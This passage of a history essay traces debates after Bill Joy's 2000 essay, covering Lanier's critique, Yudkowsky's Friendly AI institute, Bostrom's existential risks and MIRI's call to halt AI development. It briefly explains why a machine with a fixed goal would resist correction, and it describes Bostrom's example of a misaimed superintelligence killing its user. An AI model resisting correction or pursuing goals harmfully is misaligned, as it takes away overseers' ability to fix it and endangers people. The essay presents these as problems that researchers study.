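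People used words like "extinction" for different things, which makes their disagreement about human continuity easy to miss. On the day Joy's essay appeared, a member of the Extropians' mailing list who had not yet read it tried to separate these meanings in *Re: The Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). No Extropian wanted gray goo or an engineered plague to kill everyone and leave nothing behind. But most could accept a humanity that had changed completely, even one without biological bodies, while much of the public would consider that no better than dying out. Moravec went further and could accept a future in which no human survived in any form, provided our robots did.

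Moravec, most Extropians and Joy could agree on a forecast and still disagree about how alarming it was, because they defined extinction differently. Suppose the forecast gave a 10 percent chance that everyone dies and leaves no successors, a 20 percent chance that robots displace people, and a 40 percent chance that people turn into machines. The risk of extinction would be 10 percent by Moravec's definition, 30 percent by that of most Extropians, and 70 percent by Joy's.

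The post called it "mindless genetic programming" to resist being replaced by our machines when we accept being replaced by our children. But a preference can have an evolutionary origin and still be worth keeping. Natural selection also gave people their love for their children, which Moravec relied on when he called robots our offspring.

In letters to *Wired*, several people took sides on this question without discussing any particular danger. Stephen Miller, who edited a business magazine, compared Joy to a dinosaur whining that it would not be the final step in evolution. Samantha Atkins, a software architect, promised to fight any attempt to stop the technology, because she believed humanity could survive only by transforming itself. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT who studied children's relationships with robots, wanted people to think harder about "what is most precious to us".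 She expected they would then find the idea of robots replacing them more troubling.

### Lanier's half a manifesto

In the autumn of 2000, the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier attacked both Joy's fears and Kurzweil's hopes in "One Half a Manifesto". He called their shared outlook "cybernetic totalism". Its followers, he wrote, believe that information is the best way to understand reality, that people are only patterns of information, and that their inner experience is an illusion or does not matter. He said they also believe that something like Darwinian evolution explains all creativity, that faster chips will bring better software, and that computers will take control of matter and life, perhaps around 2020. Lanier himself did not think computers deserved empathy.

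Lanier aimed his most practical objection at the belief about software. Ten years earlier, he recalled, his laptop had needed about an hour to index its files. His new one was far faster but had to run overnight. One reason is that doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the work. A computer that doubles in speed every eighteen months becomes about 100 times as fast in ten years. If it also stores 100 times as much data, and the work grows as the amount of data to the power of 1.5, then the time it needs changes by a factor of:

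100<sup>1.5</sup> ÷ 100 = 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10

A one-hour job would then take ten hours. Lanier also complained that software "breaks before it bends" and that programmers have to build on old code nobody can afford to replace. He joked that a Windows crash would probably save humanity just as superintelligent robots were about to consume it.

Lanier's argument had a hopeful side. If software stayed bad, the madman in Joy's scenario would still find it slow and expensive to design a new organism. Lanier called the most annoying features of computers "the best insurance our species has". He was more afraid that the rich would buy near-immortality and genetically improved children until they became practically a separate species.

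He had allowed that "unforeseen intellectual achievements" might solve the software problem, and to a large extent they have. Language models can handle misspellings and vague requests that software in 2000 could not, and they can write software themselves. The protection Lanier expected from software's limitations is therefore much weaker, though biologists still have to make their designs work in living cells.

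Lanier's point about human judgement has held up better. He pointed out that a computer could pass the Turing test either because it had become smarter or because the judge had become less discerning. He wrote that we "make ourselves stupid in order to make the computer software seem smart", and gave the example of Americans who were already borrowing money they did not need to improve the credit ratings that simple programs gave them.

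Lanier's point fills a gap in the argument Joy borrowed from Kaczynski, who thought people would hand decisions to machines because machines would make better ones. Lanier showed that people defer even to machines that decide badly, if enough banks or employers use them. A society could become dependent on machines in this way long before anyone built an intelligent one, and better software would not necessarily free it.

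Lanier concluded that particular people would be responsible for whatever happened, and that "treating technology as if it were autonomous is the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy." He shared Joy's concern for humans as they are but not his view of technology as escaping control. He told MetroActive in 2001 that his world had "gone nuts for liking computers too much".

Joy's critics believed that he liked computer science. The American Prospect said he had "affirmed his loyalty to the cause" by declaring his delight in the field before he attacked its elite. Kurzweil welcomed the same declaration in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, but added that it was not always clear whether Joy had "another half to his manifesto". This doubt was unfair, because Joy's cheerful article in *Fortune* had already shown that he did.

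### What historians and critics made of the episode

Brand, Kelly, Sterling, and Freeman and George Dyson replied to Lanier on the website Edge only months after they had replied to Joy in *Wired*. Edge grew out of the Reality Club, an invitation-only discussion group started in 1981 by the literary agent John Brockman. Whole Earth Redux's *Reality as They Made It* describes Brockman as a matchmaker who brought intellectuals together and publicized the resulting networks. Fred Turner found a similar pattern in Brand's career, and *Wired* treated Joy in much the same way. It published his essay, printed the replies and then promoted the argument as a conversation that everyone ought to join. The magazine had done a great deal to spread the ideas Joy was attacking, but it also benefited from the attack.

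The historian Patrick McCray places the essay in the history of nanotechnology in *The Visioneers* (2012). Early in 2000, just before Joy made gray goo famous, the American government announced a large nanotechnology research programme. Scientists who wanted the money, such as the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley, argued publicly that Drexler's assemblers were impossible and that frightening people with them would damage the field. Drexler, who had warned about gray goo himself, lost much of his influence over the field he had popularized. Joy had hoped to slow nanotechnology down, but less ambitious work continued to receive funding.

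More recent critics have examined what the two sides shared. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres place the Extropians, Kurzweil's followers and many of today's AI safety researchers in one family of ideologies, which they connect to eugenics. Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) argues, much as Lanier had about Kurzweil and Joy, that Silicon Valley's hopes of paradise and fears of extinction both depend on implausible ideas about runaway technology.

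These critics are right that the hopes and fears had a common origin, since many of the same people discussed nanotechnology, immortality and human extinction, often at the same conferences. But where a fear came from does not show whether it is justified. Becker's skepticism has held up well on assemblers but less well on AI, which has advanced much faster than most skeptics expected. Grouping Joy with Kurzweil also hides their disagreement over whether to stop developing these technologies.

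In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, a 2003 interview with Joy for *Wired*, Reiss called the essay a "Cassandra cry". In Greek myth, Cassandra's prophecies were true but nobody believed them. Joy's experience was in some ways the opposite, since many people believed him but his most specific predictions, about nanotechnology, have not come true.

### The missing research on machine goals

Almost nobody in the debate proposed research on how to give powerful machines goals that are safe for people. Moravec had sketched a design for law-abiding robot companies in 1993, and Kelly wanted people to teach robots good values. Only one of the 85 letters in *Wired*, from the consultant Ian Kahn, suggested building a rule into the machines. Kahn pointed out that Isaac Asimov had added a law to the three in his robot stories, forbidding a robot to harm humanity or let it come to harm. Kahn noted that he was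 assuming such constraints were possible.

Robert Charpentier, who worked for a packaging company, thought no constraints were necessary. He argued that a purely logical machine would see that endless reproduction was pointless and either shut itself down or serve people. But logic only helps a machine reach the goals it has, so a machine built to make as many copies of itself as possible would have no reason to find reproduction pointless.

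At Stanford, Joy came close to the problem of how to specify a machine's goals. According to an attendee, he worried most about computers' "mindlessness", because they had no values to govern their behaviour. A machine could work exactly as designed, for well-meaning owners, and still do something terrible, which makes this danger different from a terrorist's plague or an accidental leak of replicators. But Joy's remedies were inspections, oaths and insurance, and none of them would help an engineer work out how to specify a goal.

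One small group did make this its subject, though it began with a plan to build the machine. On 1 January 2000, more than two months before Joy's essay appeared, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a largely self-taught 20-year-old on the Extropians' mailing list, announced a plan to create an intelligence greater than any human's. His announcement, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, gave 2010 as the target date. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed starting with a "seed AI" that would improve itself until "it can decide what to do next". Yudkowsky was deliberately pursuing an outcome that Kaczynski had feared people would drift into, in which machines decide everything.

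Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes the mission on the institute's tax forms: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence." By spring 2001, according to Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, the institute was studying "goal architectures for benevolence" and trying to interest other AI projects in them, though it still intended to build the first superhuman AI itself. Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* makes the institute's change of focus sound sharper than it was, saying that the original purpose was to accelerate AI and that the institute turned to the risks in 2005.

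Yudkowsky took Joy's warning more seriously than many Extropians did. In February 2001 another member of the list mocked Joy for saying that people were close to perfecting "extreme evil". Yudkowsky answered that Joy was "perfectly right". In *Re: Bill Joy again* (2001), he wrote that the threats were "more or less real" but that the remedies were "unworkable". He added that if aliens landed, Joy would run around in circles screaming, while he himself hoped to ask to see their passports, like the officials in the film *Men in Black*.

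A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist correction, because changing the goal makes it less likely to be achieved. *Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length work published that June, proposed that a machine instead treat its stated goals as an imperfect description of what its programmers were trying to express. If a programmer then said that a goal was wrong, the machine would learn something about its real aim and would have a reason to accept the change.

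Even with this approach, the programmers still have to specify what the machine is trying to learn and whose corrections count, and a mistake there might be just as hard to correct. Nobody in 2001 could build such a machine. But Yudkowsky was asking an engineering question that Joy and most of his critics had left out. Drexler wrote in an endorsement that the institute had begun to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots in the picture of humanity's future".

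There is no good evidence that Joy's essay led to the founding of Yudkowsky's institute, and Yudkowsky's plan for it predated the essay. Joy and the institute had acquaintances in common, however. Yudkowsky was a senior associate of the Foresight Institute, whose first conference Joy had attended, and he and his colleagues held a session on the Singularity at Foresight's gathering in April 2001.

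### Bostrom's alternative to relinquishment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Yale, also spoke at that gathering. He presented an early version of a paper on what he called existential risks, meaning events that would wipe out intelligent life on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. *Existential Risks* (2002) thanks Joy for discussions, and John Leslie and Robert Freitas for comments. The acknowledgment to Joy is the clearest documented link between him and the field that became AI safety, though Bostrom does not say what he took from their conversations.

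Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent, and he complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about such disasters. One risk he described was a superintelligence with badly chosen goals. If asked to solve a mathematical problem, it might turn the solar system into a computer to do so, killing the person who asked.

Bostrom agreed with Joy that the new technologies would not need rare materials or large factories, and with Joy's critics that some people would therefore evade a ban. The ban on ozone-destroying chemicals can tolerate a few violations, but a single breach of Joy's ban could be fatal if somebody released a destructive replicator. Joy's remedy, if applied broadly enough, would also permanently halt progress, which was itself an existential disaster by Bostrom's definition because humanity would never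 reach its potential.

Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. If researchers were on course to build a weapon in 10 years and a defence against it in 15, people would be exposed for 5 years. Halving the speed of all research would double that period to 10 years, because the weapon would arrive in 20 years and the defence in 30. Delaying the weapon by 3 years and bringing the defence forward by 2 would eliminate the period of exposure, because both would arrive in 13 years.

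This exposes a weakness in a general slowdown like the one Brand suggested, though slowing down would also give governments more time to agree on rules. Bostrom's plan has a weakness too, because it requires people to know in advance which research favours the defence, and they could not agree about the 1918 flu genome even after it was published.

Bostrom, who was looking for a practical alternative to relinquishment, was also willing to consider more force than Joy had suggested. He wrote that if a country refused to regulate assemblers and persuasion failed, other countries might have to threaten or attack it. Joy had asked only for inspections, although John Gilmore had accused him of inviting a police state.

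He wanted superintelligence to come early, before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could help people manage the other dangers, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. AI has come first. But the advice works only if people learn to give AI safe goals in time, and the institute that took up that problem no longer expects people to solve it in time.

The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes itself as the first organization to work on aligning superintelligence as a technical problem, and says that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". It calls for everyone to stop developing AI until researchers have solved the problem, which amounts to conditional relinquishment of a whole field. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025)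 and proposed an international treaty to control the advanced chips that AI needs. Inspectors could count those chips, an advantage that Joy's inspectors would have lacked.
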